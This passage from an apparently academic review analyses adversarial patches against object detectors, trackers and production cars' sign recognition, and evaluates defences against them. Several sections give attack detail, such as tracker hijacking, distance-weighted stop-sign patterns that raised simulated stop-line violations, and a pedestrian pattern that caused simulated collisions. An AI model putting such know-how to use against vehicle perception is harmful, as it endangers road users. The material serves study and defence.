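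Requiring a patch to look natural can't make the strongest available attack stronger, because an unrestricted search could also have chosen the natural-looking patch. *MVPatch* (2023) tested the effect of giving naturalness increasing weight in the objective. The patches' naturalness score rose from 35.59 to 81.01, while the detector's mAP rose from 32.30% to 39.69%, which means a weaker attack. Feedback from 20 participants suggested that people generally found patches more natural above a score of 75. Making a patch look acceptable would therefore raise mAP by about 7 points, a modest loss for the attacker, though these figures don't show whether such a patch would lose more effectiveness than a garish one when printed and filmed.

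### Why not just cover the sign?

Gilmer and colleagues raise a more serious objection. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, works on every model, and is unaffected by lighting, angle or image resizing. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway. They argue that if an attacker can reach the same goal more easily without causing a labelling error, research on labelling errors may be missing something important about that system's security.

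They apply the same reasoning to other cases. Someone who alters a licence plate so that a camera misreads it may only trigger a review by a person, so mud or a retractable cover makes more sense because it also defeats human reviewers. Someone who has to get past both a face-recognition system and a guard needs a good disguise, not just glasses that fool the machine.

Gilmer and his colleagues mainly criticised research on defences against tiny changes. That part of their criticism doesn't apply to patches, which nobody claims are invisible, and Gilmer himself co-wrote the original *Adversarial Patch* paper. But he and his colleagues also discuss the altered stop signs of Evtimov and colleagues, which were plainly visible, and say that they took far more effort than covering the sign.

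The objection is largely right for hiding a stop sign. Lovisotto and colleagues accept the comparison with removing the sign and use it as their reason for projecting light. One reply is that human drivers also notice a missing sign, and someone may report it, whereas people can still read a sign with a few stickers on it. A patch is therefore useful to an attacker who wants machines to fail while people notice nothing wrong, which is a narrower aim than causing an accident by any means.

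The reply is stronger when the attacker has other goals. Covering an object doesn't make a detector classify a red traffic light as green or a car as a bus. An attacker who wants a detector to find a stop sign where there is none could put up a real one, but human drivers would obey it too.

Comparing a trained patch with a plain grey one partly tests the objection that an attacker could simply cover the object, for example by putting a bag over a sign. In Wu and colleagues' digital tests on YOLOv2, the trained patch lowered AP for people far more than a grey patch of the same size did. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because an attacker could use a bigger piece of cardboard.

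### Are patches popular because they are easy to study?

Gilmer and colleagues explain how a convenient problem can come to dominate a field. Researchers first proposed limiting attacks to faint noise as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. The clear rules led to many papers, but the best solutions mostly didn't carry over.

Researchers may have favored patches partly because they are easy to test digitally. A researcher can paste a square onto thousands of photographs in an afternoon, without needing a camera, a car or a closed road. Guesmi and colleagues found that most research on adversarial attacks is still digital, which they attribute to the difficulty of working in physical space. Yuan and Zhang say they deliberately limited their scope to flat, fixed patches, and that three-dimensional attacks would need different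 assumptions about materials and manufacture.

Papers also often make convenient assumptions about what the attacker knows. Woo and Lee, for example, assume that an attacker hiding a vehicle has white-box access to the detector, and justify this as a way to measure the upper bound of the detector's vulnerability. That is reasonable for testing a defence, but a typical driver doesn't have such access.

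The model may still be right, since a threat can be both easy to study and real. Gilmer and colleagues propose a better test, which is to start from attacks that people have carried out against real systems. Their example is a spam filter designed to cope with deliberate misspellings, which spammers were already using. Patch researchers have mostly started from imagined attackers, such as the truck driver in Hoory and colleagues' study who wants to avoid a speed camera, or the driver in Shapira and colleagues' study who wants a bus's priority at traffic lights.

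### Where the model fits and where it doesn't

The model fits best when the attacker is also the target. A person who wants to pass a camera without being detected owns their clothes, can wear the same ones every day and doesn't know in advance what the camera will record. They can't avoid detection by staying away, because they want to be there. A blanket over the head would defeat the detector but attract people's attention. But if cameras may film them from any side, they need a texture over the whole garment rather than a patch on the chest.

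The single-patch model fits a vehicle hiding from an overhead camera even better in some respects. The roof is fairly flat and faces the camera, and a patch on it moves with the vehicle and is visible to few people on the street. A tarpaulin would hide a parked car as well or better, but it can't be used while driving. The fit is weaker on the attacker's knowledge, because the owner is unlikely to know which detector is processing the images.

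Road signs fit this model less well. The sign belongs to someone else, and because it stays in one place, the attacker can prepare for a single location. Cruder sabotage is also easier than making a patch. A sticker makes sense mainly if the attacker wants a particular wrong label or wants human drivers not to notice the attack. An attacker targeting one chosen vehicle at dusk would more plausibly use a projector.

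The one-patch-on-the-object model fits worst when the attacker wants a detector to miss other people or their property. Someone who wants a car to overlook pedestrians can't put a patch on each of them. Lee and Kolter's off-object patch suits that attacker better, but a webcam demonstration doesn't show that a roadside sign would work from the distance where a car has to start braking.

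## When missed detections become failures of a whole system

Whether a self-driving car brakes normally depends on more than a single camera frame. A tracker and a planner usually come between the detector and the brakes. The tracker links detections from successive frames into one moving object, and the planner chooses the car's path and speed. Some cars also have a map or a second kind of sensor.

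A hiding patch succeeds at the frame level if the detector misses the object in one image. It succeeds at the system level only if the car using the detector then does something wrong, such as driving over a stop line. Most published success rates are frame-level. Even the strict rule in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, under which any overlapping box counts as a failed attack, scores each image separately.

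### How a tracker bridges missing detections

A tracker estimates each object's position and speed. For every new frame, it predicts where the object should be, looks for a detected box nearby and corrects its estimate. Detectors make mistakes even without an attacker, so trackers usually start tracking an object only after several detections in a row and drop it only after a longer run of misses.

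Suppose a tracker drops an object after 10 consecutive misses, and the detector misses it in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the other frames. The chance that 10 given frames are all misses is

$$P=p^{10}$$

Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign poster hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 72.5% of outdoor frames. At that rate, $P$ is about 4%. $P$ rises to about 20% at a rate of 85%, which is close to their indoor results, and to about 82% at a rate of 98%.

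These figures apply to a single stretch of 10 frames, and a longer approach contains many such stretches. Over 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames per second, a miss rate of 72.5% produces at least one run of 10 misses about 49% of the time. The tracker would then also have difficulty recovering the object. If it needs six detections in a row to start again, the chance of detecting the object in all of any given six consecutive frames is only 0.04%.

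Real misses aren't independent, because successive frames show nearly the same distance, angle and light. In an approach of 40 frames, the detector might miss the sign in 29, which is again 72.5%. If the misses are spread evenly, there are never more than three in a row and the tracker keeps the sign throughout, but it is certain to drop the sign if all 29 are consecutive.

Clustering therefore makes long runs of misses more likely, which helps the attacker. But it also groups the 11 detections together, and these are enough to start tracking the sign again. With the same average miss rate, the attack fails if these detections come just before the last point at which the car can brake, but the car may detect the sign too late to stop if they come at the end of the approach.

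### Moving the tracked object instead of hiding it

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, studied a tracker that starts tracking an object after 6 detections and drops it only after 60 consecutive frames without one. They concluded that an attack that only hides the object needs a success rate of over 98%, based on the fraction 59/60. If misses were independent, even that rate wouldn't be enough, since the detector would miss the object in all 60 frames only 36% of the time. If misses cluster, a much lower average rate could be enough, because a patch that hid the object for 60 consecutive frames, about two seconds, would make the tracker drop it even if the patch never worked again.

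An attack called tracker hijacking exploits the tracker's predictions. For a few frames, the patch removes the box around a car and creates a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the car and estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the attack stops and the real box returns, the tracker's predicted position has drifted too far away to match it.

The false track can then persist for up to 60 frames, or two seconds, and the real car has no track until the detector has found it six times in a row, which takes a fifth of a second. A parked car might therefore seem to pull out into the road, or a car in front might seem to move out of the way. The false track looks like the more serious problem, since two seconds is long enough to cause an emergency stop, whereas a car at 30 mph travels less than three metres in a fifth of a second.

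Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 clips from a driving dataset, with YOLOv3 as the detector. They hand-picked the clips from a random sample of 100 to suit one of the two scenarios. Attacking three consecutive frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most about 25% for an attack that only hid the car. They counted an attack as successful when the car's real box no longer matched any existing track. They didn't test the effect on a planner or whether the car would crash.

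These tests were all digital, and the method computes a new pattern for each attacked frame. A printed patch can't change between frames or disappear after the third one, so the result shows a weakness in trackers but not that a universal patch can exploit it. *PapMOT* (2025) came closer to showing this with printable patches that disrupt a tracker's matching of pedestrians between frames, but its tests didn't include driving.

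### Simulated drives past printed stop signs

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) combined filmed signs with a simulated car to test whether published attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs using three attacks: Eykholt and colleagues' method, Zhao and colleagues' stickers, and the attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They filmed the signs at the roadside from 45 metres down to 4, then measured how often each of four detectors found them in each section of the approach.

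The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from the open-source driving system Baidu Apollo, and standard controls for steering and braking. As the car approached a simulated stop sign, the software randomly deleted detections at the rate measured for the car's distance from the sign. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line, even though one had an average frame-level success rate of 71.2%. The detection rates explain why. The table gives them for Eykholt and colleagues' attack on YOLOv2 and the *Fooling the Eyes* attack on YOLOv5:

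| Distance | YOLOv2, unaltered sign | YOLOv2, attacked | YOLOv5, unaltered sign | YOLOv5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
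| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is YOLOv2's miss rate averaged over the nine sections. But YOLOv2 also missed the unaltered sign an average of 66.4% of the time, because it couldn't find any sign beyond 20 metres, so the pattern accounts for only about 5 percentage points. For YOLOv5, the average miss rate was 41.0% with the pattern and 26.0% without it.

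The pattern did affect YOLOv5, but mostly beyond 25 metres. At 35 mph, the simulated car needed about 20 metres to stop. Between 25 and 20 metres, just before it had to brake, the detector still found the sign in 88.2% of frames, which was enough for the tracker to pick it up in time.

The zero violation rate depends on how hard the car can brake. When Wang and colleagues limited braking to a gentle 3.4 m/s², the car committed violations at 35 mph with the same pattern in 20% of runs using Apollo's tracker settings and 50% using those of another open-source system. Stopping from that speed at that rate takes about 36 metres ($v^2/2a$), so the car had to start braking while the detector was still missing the sign. YOLOv5 has trouble detecting even an unaltered sign at that distance, so the pattern may not have caused all of these violations.

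Deleting detections at random also treats each miss as independent of the others. YOLOv3, for example, missed Zhao and colleagues' sign in 9.6% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. If misses are independent, the chance of six in a row is less than one in a million. If the detector instead misses the sign in every frame of that section or in none, about one approach in ten would contain such a run. The simulation could therefore have understated the danger.

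Wang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks failed because they were optimised with equal weight on every size at which the sign appears, which overrepresents close views. A sign's width in pixels, $s$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at a constant speed the number of frames the car spends near a given size is proportional to $1/s^2$. For example, the sign takes twice as long to grow from 30 to 60 pixels as from 60 to 120. Many of the close views also come after the car can no longer stop in time.

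The researchers made new patterns with the correct mix of sizes, limited to the stretch of road where a detection still matters. Violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs on average. Against YOLOv5, the rate was 10% at 25 mph (after a further change to the pattern), 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. Faster cars must start braking farther away, where the patterns work better. The attacks were still white-box, and all the drives were simulated.

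Pedestrians were easier to hide from the system than stop signs. In a similar simulation, the researchers digitally placed adversarial patterns on a pedestrian. The original adversarial T-shirt pattern led to a collision in about 47% of runs, and a redesigned one in 82%. So the failure of published stop-sign attacks doesn't mean that frame-level attacks are harmless in general.

### Published attacks on four production cars

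Several of the same researchers then tested four commercially available cars that read road signs with a camera (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They don't say which cars they tested, but all four are among five models they list: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 from 2023, and the Hyundai Tucson from 2024. One car could read only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both.

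No code was available for the same three attacks, so the researchers recreated them and optimised each on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN. They knew nothing about the cars' internal models, so success depended on the attacks transferring from those two detectors to the cars. They drove each car past the altered signs three times per pattern, at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car's display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign.

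Six patterns and five combinations of car and sign type gave 30 tests. In 28 of them, the car recognised the sign every time. The other two attacks succeeded in all three runs, both against stop signs on the car that reads both types of sign. They were Eykholt and colleagues' attack generated using Faster R-CNN and Zhao and colleagues' attack generated using YOLOv5. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

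Transfer rates between research models poorly predicted success on the cars. The *Fooling the Eyes* attack had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and its paper had reported success against a production car, but it failed in every test here. Eykholt and colleagues' attack had the lowest rate, 18.9%, and succeeded in one test.

"100%" here means three runs out of three, which would happen one time in eight even if the true rate were only 50%. The low speed also made detection easier. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the system had about six times as many frames in which to find the sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by all five brands, including the brand they didn't test, and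 assumed that all of a brand's models behave alike.

### Signs that a car remembers

While looking for the reason, the researchers found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is gone. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, and stopped doing so only after passing the place where they had detected it. Wang and colleagues call this "spatial memorization" and distinguish it from tracking, which typically bridges gaps of at most three seconds.

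With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work during the whole approach, because one sufficiently long detection is enough for the car to store the sign. A creation attack needs to work only once. To estimate the effect, the researchers divide an approach of $d$ metres into $n$ equal sections. If a hiding attack succeeds in a share $h_i$ of the frames in section $i$, and a creation attack in a share $a_i$, their system-level scores are

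$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{\,d/(nvt)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is how long the car must detect a sign before storing it. The exponent is the number of chances to store the sign in each section.

Eykholt and colleagues' pattern, for example, hid the sign from YOLOv2 in an average of 56.8% of frames across six 5-metre sections. From nearest to farthest, the rates were 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100%. At 30 mph, a car crosses each section in 0.37 seconds. If the car needs exactly that long to remember a sign, the exponent is 1 and the score is the product of the six rates, or about 0.65%. The true value of $t$ is unknown, so the researchers averaged the score over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds, which gave 6.6%.

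Hiding a sign can be much harder than creating a false one. If a car has five chances to store a sign, and both attacks succeed half the time on each chance, hiding succeeds with probability $0.5^5\approx 3.1\%$ and creation with probability $1-0.5^5\approx 96.9\%$. With two chances, the figures are 25% and 75%.

These scores again assume independence, this time between sections of the approach. If an attack works in every section on half of all days and in none on the others, both probabilities are 50% and the gap disappears. Real attacks probably fall between these two cases, so the gap of 93.8 points is an extreme value. The direction of the effect is more certain, because a creation attack can never score lower than a hiding attack that has the same success rate in each section.

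The new scores reverse the ranking of Zhao and colleagues' two attacks. Measured by frames, their hiding attack was about three times as successful as their creation attack on the detector they were made for. When the system's memory is taken into account, hiding scored 45.1% and creation 87.6% on that detector, and 12.4% and 64.2% on six others. The nested design that Zhao and colleagues used to make invented signs work at more distances also helps much less at the system level. Adding it to Eykholt and colleagues' creation attack raised the average frame-level rate from under 70% to over 80%, but the system-level score only from 98.2% to 100%.

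Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason why the published attacks failed on production cars. Their results only partly support this. The only car that any attack fooled had such a memory, and the one car without it recognised the stop sign in every test. Differences between the cars' detectors and the research models could explain the failures just as well.

Invented signs have done much better on production cars. Ma and colleagues' generated signs appeared on two cars' displays in 97% of runs, compared with 6.67% for hiding, although the attacks and test conditions differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. After each run, they moved the car away and cleared its memory so that an earlier detection couldn't carry over. A single detection doesn't always affect driving, because it can come too late for the car to react, as happened with Zhao and colleagues' invented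 sign in Ma and colleagues' simulator.

If an attack changes the label a detector gives a sign, the outcome would depend on whether a new reading replaces the stored one. An attack on a speed limit sign has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading, but close up if the car uses the latest one. The researchers raised this question but didn't test it.

### Other sensors, and planners without a detector list

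A second sensor can prevent a missed detection from becoming an accident. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can detect an object in the road whatever colours are printed on it. Wang and colleagues suggest checking camera detections of pedestrians against lidar, though they don't consider this a complete defence. Lidar is less useful for reading a sign, whose meaning is mostly in its colours and text. In the commercial study, Wang and colleagues looked at 13 car brands with sign recognition and found no evidence that 12 of them used anything except the camera for it. A car could use a map to identify a stop sign that its camera missed on a public road, but the map wouldn't include one that researchers had just put on a parking roof.

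In August 2026, Bill Swearingen tested a patterned car against a roadside licence-plate camera and said "We proved it was effective", according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). In the video evidence, however, the camera still detected the car in some runs but failed to trigger in a later one, according to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026).

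Some newer driving systems use an end-to-end planner, a network that turns camera images directly into a path for the car instead of passing a list of detected objects to a separate planner. An attacker can therefore target the path itself. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested this on recorded driving data. A single universal patch led to a collision rate of 13.6%, compared with 38.4% for digital changes computed separately for each frame. The paper attributes the difference to the patch having to work in many different scenes without adapting to any of them. One planner had a collision rate of at most 3.7% with the patch, but it did much worse under the digital attack, so its resistance to the patch isn't evidence of general robustness.

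## How detectors are defended against patches

Trackers and lidar can make up for some missed detections, but they weren't designed to stop patches. Most defences designed to stop patches exploit their main limitation, which is that a patch can change any pixel inside its own area but none outside it. A defender can erase that area if they find it, or otherwise cover different parts of the picture in turn until one cover hides the patch.

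Covering parts of the picture works well as a defense for classifiers. *CrossCert* (2024) describes an approach in which the defender prepares a set of masks so that any patch of the assumed size lies completely under at least one of them. The classifier labels the picture once under each mask, and the defender checks whether all these labels match the label for the uncovered picture.

Suppose a classifier labels a clean photograph "dog" under every mask, and an attacker adds a patch that changes the label to "cat". One of the masks covers the whole patch. Under that mask, the attacked photograph is identical to the clean one, so the classifier still labels it "dog", and the disagreement triggers a warning. This works for any pattern on the patch, so the defender doesn't have to test patterns. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a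 certified accuracy of 82.0% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, for a square patch covering 1% of the picture.

A detector normally gives different results for differently masked copies of a picture, even without a patch, because it should report one person fewer when a mask covers a pedestrian. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) addresses a task between classification and detection, in which a model lists all the classes in a picture but draws no boxes. Its certified average precision (AP) on COCO photographs was 44.9%.

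### Finding the patch and erasing it

The most direct defence adds a step before the detector that looks for a patch and replaces its pixels, usually with black. The main methods differ in how they recognise one:

- LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.
- Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually hard to predict.
- SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained on examples of patches.
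- NutNet uses a network trained to reproduce only ordinary images, so it reproduces a patch badly.
- PAD looks for areas that don't fit their surroundings.

Each method assumes something about what patches look like. Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, pointed out that smooth patches without fine detail are also possible, which undermines methods such as LGS. They instead trained a network to mask whatever harms a particular detector:

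$$\min_\xi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_P\;L\big(f(x'\odot g_\xi(x')),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x'$ is the image with patch $P$, $g_\xi(x')$ is a mask with values from 0 (erase) to 1 (keep), $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the detector's error. The inner step searches for the patch that does the most harm with the current masking network in place, and the outer step adjusts that network. The detector $f$ never changes, so it stays accurate on ordinary pictures.

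On COCO, a patch optimised for 30 steps lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 52.3 to 26.1 without the masking network, and to 46.8 with it. A patch of random noise lowered the undefended detector's mAP to 48.1. The network therefore recovered nearly all the mAP lost to the pattern itself, although it was trained only on 10-step patches. But the training and test patches were made by the same procedure, so the result is little evidence of how well the network handles other kinds of patch.

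Erasing a patch can also erase the object. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, PAD did well in digital tests, but many other defences did better on photographs of printed patches. PAD tended to mistake people for patches and erase them, so the detector missed them.

### Training on patched images

Instead of altering the input image, a defender can also train the detector on images that contain patches, with the correct boxes as the answers. This takes more work than it does for a classifier, because the training is most useful when each patch is where it does the most harm, and a street scene may contain a dozen people, each with their own worst position. If the patch is always in the same place on the object, the detector may also learn to use it as a clue to where the box should go.

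*PBCAT* places a patch at a random position within each object's box and divides it into 64 squares. It computes one gradient for the whole image and keeps the 32 squares to which the detector is most sensitive. It also adds faint noise to the entire image.

After training on patches alone, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 35.4% for people carrying a patch like that of Thys and colleagues, slightly below the ordinary detector's 37.3%. Adding noise raised this to 72.8%, and selecting the squares raised it to 77.6%. Patches alone may have failed partly because the training patches could change a pixel by only 64 brightness levels out of 255, far less than a real patch can. Making the training patches larger didn't solve the problem, and the largest ones made the detector less robust.

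An attacker can respond by making a new patch for the retrained detector. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* repeats this cycle of attack and retraining for five rounds with YOLOv10. When trained on only the latest patches, each new detector did worse than its predecessor against the patches from the round before. Keeping all the old patches in the training set prevented this, but new patches still worked. In the simplest version of the experiment, the patches lowered AP by an average of 0.10 more than grey squares did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper concludes that training on patches isn't enough by itself.

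### ObjectSeeker's guarantee about boxes

A certified defence proves that no patch within stated limits, whatever its colours, can succeed on a given object. *ObjectSeeker* does this for disappearance attacks, and it runs without being given the patch's position, shape or size.

The defence places 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse. Including a run on the full picture, the detector runs 121 times. Any line that misses the patch has one side with no patch pixels. If the patch is on a car's right-hand door, for example, a vertical line just to the left of it leaves the part of the car on the other side unaltered. If the detector recognises the car from that part, no pattern on the door can prevent it.

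The detector may produce dozens of boxes for the same car across different runs, so the defence has to remove duplicates. It deletes a box from a masked picture if a box of the same class from the full picture covers more than 60% of it, then merges the remaining boxes that overlap. An attacker who knows this rule might create a decoy box in the full picture so that the defence deletes the correct one.

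The proof limits what a decoy can do. Let $g$ be the object's true box, $m$ the good box found in a patch-free part, $d$ the decoy and $\tau$ the 60% limit, with bars for area. The decoy must cover more than $\tau|m|$ of the good box, and at most $|m\setminus g|$ of that can lie outside the object. Therefore

$$\frac{|g\cap d|}{|g|}>\frac{\tau|m|-|m\setminus g|}{|g|}$$

If the car fills 5,000 pixels and the good box covers 3,000 of them and nothing else, the decoy has to cover more than 1,800 of those 3,000 pixels, or 36% of the car, and be labeled "car", so the attacker can delete the good box only by reporting the car in another one.

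An object counts as certified if the right-hand side exceeds a chosen limit for every possible position of the patch. In the main tests the limit was zero, so any overlap was enough. This guarantee is much weaker than one about a label, which is either right or wrong. A box with the right label could cover a small part of the car, or extend far beyond it, and still satisfy the condition. The researchers also certified a stricter condition, an IoU above 0.5, but only for patches far from the object.

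The table shows the share of objects certified against one square patch covering 1% of the picture, for two detectors:

| Dataset and detector | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, Swin | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| Pascal VOC, YOLOR | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO, Swin | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

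Without an attack, the detectors were set to find 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% in COCO. When the patch is far from the object, the guarantee covers most of the objects that the detector can find. When the patch is on the object, as in most physical attacks, it covers less than a third of them. These figures are lower bounds, because the detector may still find an uncertified object during a real attack. The defence lowers AP on clean images by only about one point but needs far more computing. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, it can process an image in 40 milliseconds.

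ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers only hiding attacks. The classifier defence raises a warning if the prediction for any masked picture differs from the others, while ObjectSeeker accepts a box if any single run finds it. ObjectSeeker's rule makes objects hard to hide but doesn't stop creation attacks, because a false stop sign detected in the full picture is included in the output. A label-change attack can't remove the correct label from a certified object, but it can add a box with a wrong label in the same place.

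The limits on the patch also matter. With two patches, each covering 0.5% of the picture, dividing the picture with a single line may not leave any part free of both. The researchers therefore combined masks in pairs and certified 5.1% of objects against patches placed on them. That figure comes from only 200 images and a small sample of the possible patch positions.

The guarantee no longer holds if the patch can be any size. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues spread an adversarial texture over the whole scene, so that no half of the picture was free of it. In simulations, the share of people detected fell by 43 percentage points without a defence and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker.

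### Eleven defences in one benchmark

Defence papers often use different attacks, patch sizes and placements, which makes their results hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested eleven defences under the same conditions. The researchers used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and pasted each into 1,000 photographs. Against the hiding patches, the average AP for people was 30.7% without a defence. The table gives the results for six of the defences:

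| Defence | Average AP with patches | Lowest AP with patches | AP without patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 89.4% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | 91.4% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | 92.7% |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% | 86.6% |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | 92.7% |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | 87.9% |

The three best defences perform almost equally well on average, but NutNet does best in the worst case. PAD takes about 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for live video. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, so a defence's accuracy at finding patches is a poor measure of how well it keeps a detector from missing people.

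ObjectSeeker did worse than the best defenses against these patches. In a separate test on YOLOv3 with one patch per scene, it raised AP from 32.2% to 69.2%, while NutNet reached 87.4%. With three patches, NutNet reached 82.1%. A certificate adds protection against patches that nobody has made yet.

Defences barely helped against natural-looking patches, but these patches were weak to begin with. With a patch that resembles a dog, AP was 73.5% without a defence. SAC made no difference, and NutNet raised AP to 80.5%. A garish patch made with Thys and colleagues' method left AP at 33.9% without a defence and 72.3% with NutNet, so it was still more effective than the dog patch against NutNet.

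The researchers suggest that defences struggle with natural-looking patches because the defences learned from too narrow a range of patches. The usual explanation is that natural-looking patches have less fine detail, but the researchers found little difference in fine detail between these and other patches. Their retraining results support their explanation. SAC's average precision (AP) was only 4.2% against a patch designed for clothing, and it rose to 71.3% after they retrained SAC on patches from their collection, excluding that one.

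Removing patches can also stop creation attacks, which ObjectSeeker doesn't cover. The benchmark's supplement reports a test with only one patch, which makes YOLOv2 detect a person who isn't there. NutNet and PAD reduced the AP for these false people from 35.4% to zero, and SAC reduced it to 18.2%. In three examples of creation attacks shown in *DisPatch*, however, SAC found one patch and Jedi found none.

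### Attackers who know the defence

The patches in the main benchmark were made to fool the detector alone. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows how the defence works and optimises the patch to defeat both the detector and the defence. The benchmark study found that such attacks can get past many of the defences. SAC was easy to bypass, and LGS failed when the attacker made the patch smoother. Jedi held up better, because lowering a patch's entropy also weakens its effect on the detector.

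PAD was hardly affected, but the attack may have been too weak to test whether it is robust. The researchers couldn't compute gradients through PAD, so they could only make the patch blend in with its surroundings.

Two other studies give figures for adaptive attacks on Faster R-CNN. One is *PBCAT*, and the other is by Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. Both tested patches as well as textures that cover a person's clothing. The table gives the AP for people, with the last two rows from the 2026 study and the rest from *PBCAT*:

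| Defence | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| LGS | 24.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| NAPGuard | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| SAC | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Training on faint noise | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Training on patches and noise | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| Noise training and NAPGuard | 82.1% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
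| Noise training and wavelet masking | 88.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

The noise-trained detector had nearly the same AP in both studies, so the rows are roughly comparable. Their ranking is very different from the benchmark's. NAPGuard was among the three best there, but here it beats an undefended detector by less than 10 points on patches, and LGS does worse than no defence. Every method that only looks for patches fails almost completely against textures, because there is no small region to erase and erasing all the clothing would remove much of the person.

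The wavelet method does best in two of the three columns. A wavelet transform separates a picture into details of different sizes. Zhang and colleagues blur every area where the detail is unusually strong, then pass the picture to a detector trained on faint noise. Blurring can erase the outline of a small object, so they run the detector at four settings, one without blurring, and merge the boxes.

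The two parts are meant to counter both strong and weak patterns, by blurring the strong ones and training the detector to resist the weak ones. When Zhang and colleagues used blurring with an ordinary detector, an attacker could lower AP to 58.8% by restricting the patch to a narrow range of colours. With the noise-trained detector, the most effective of three adaptive attacks lowered AP only to 88.0%.

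The mathematical argument for this is incomplete. It proves that small changes to pixels produce only weak detail, but the defence relies on the reverse, that weak detail means small changes. A large patch in one flat colour has almost no detail except at its edges, yet it can greatly change every pixel it covers. The evidence for the defence's strength therefore comes from the attacks it was tested against, though this gap in the proof doesn't mean that a smooth patch would defeat it.

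Neither study tested NutNet or PAD, the top two defenses in the benchmark, so there are no comparable figures for them against adaptive attackers. Noise training also works better on some detectors than others. On clean photographs of people, the noise-trained Faster R-CNN had an AP of 96%, but Zhang and colleagues' noise-trained YOLOv8 had only 66%.
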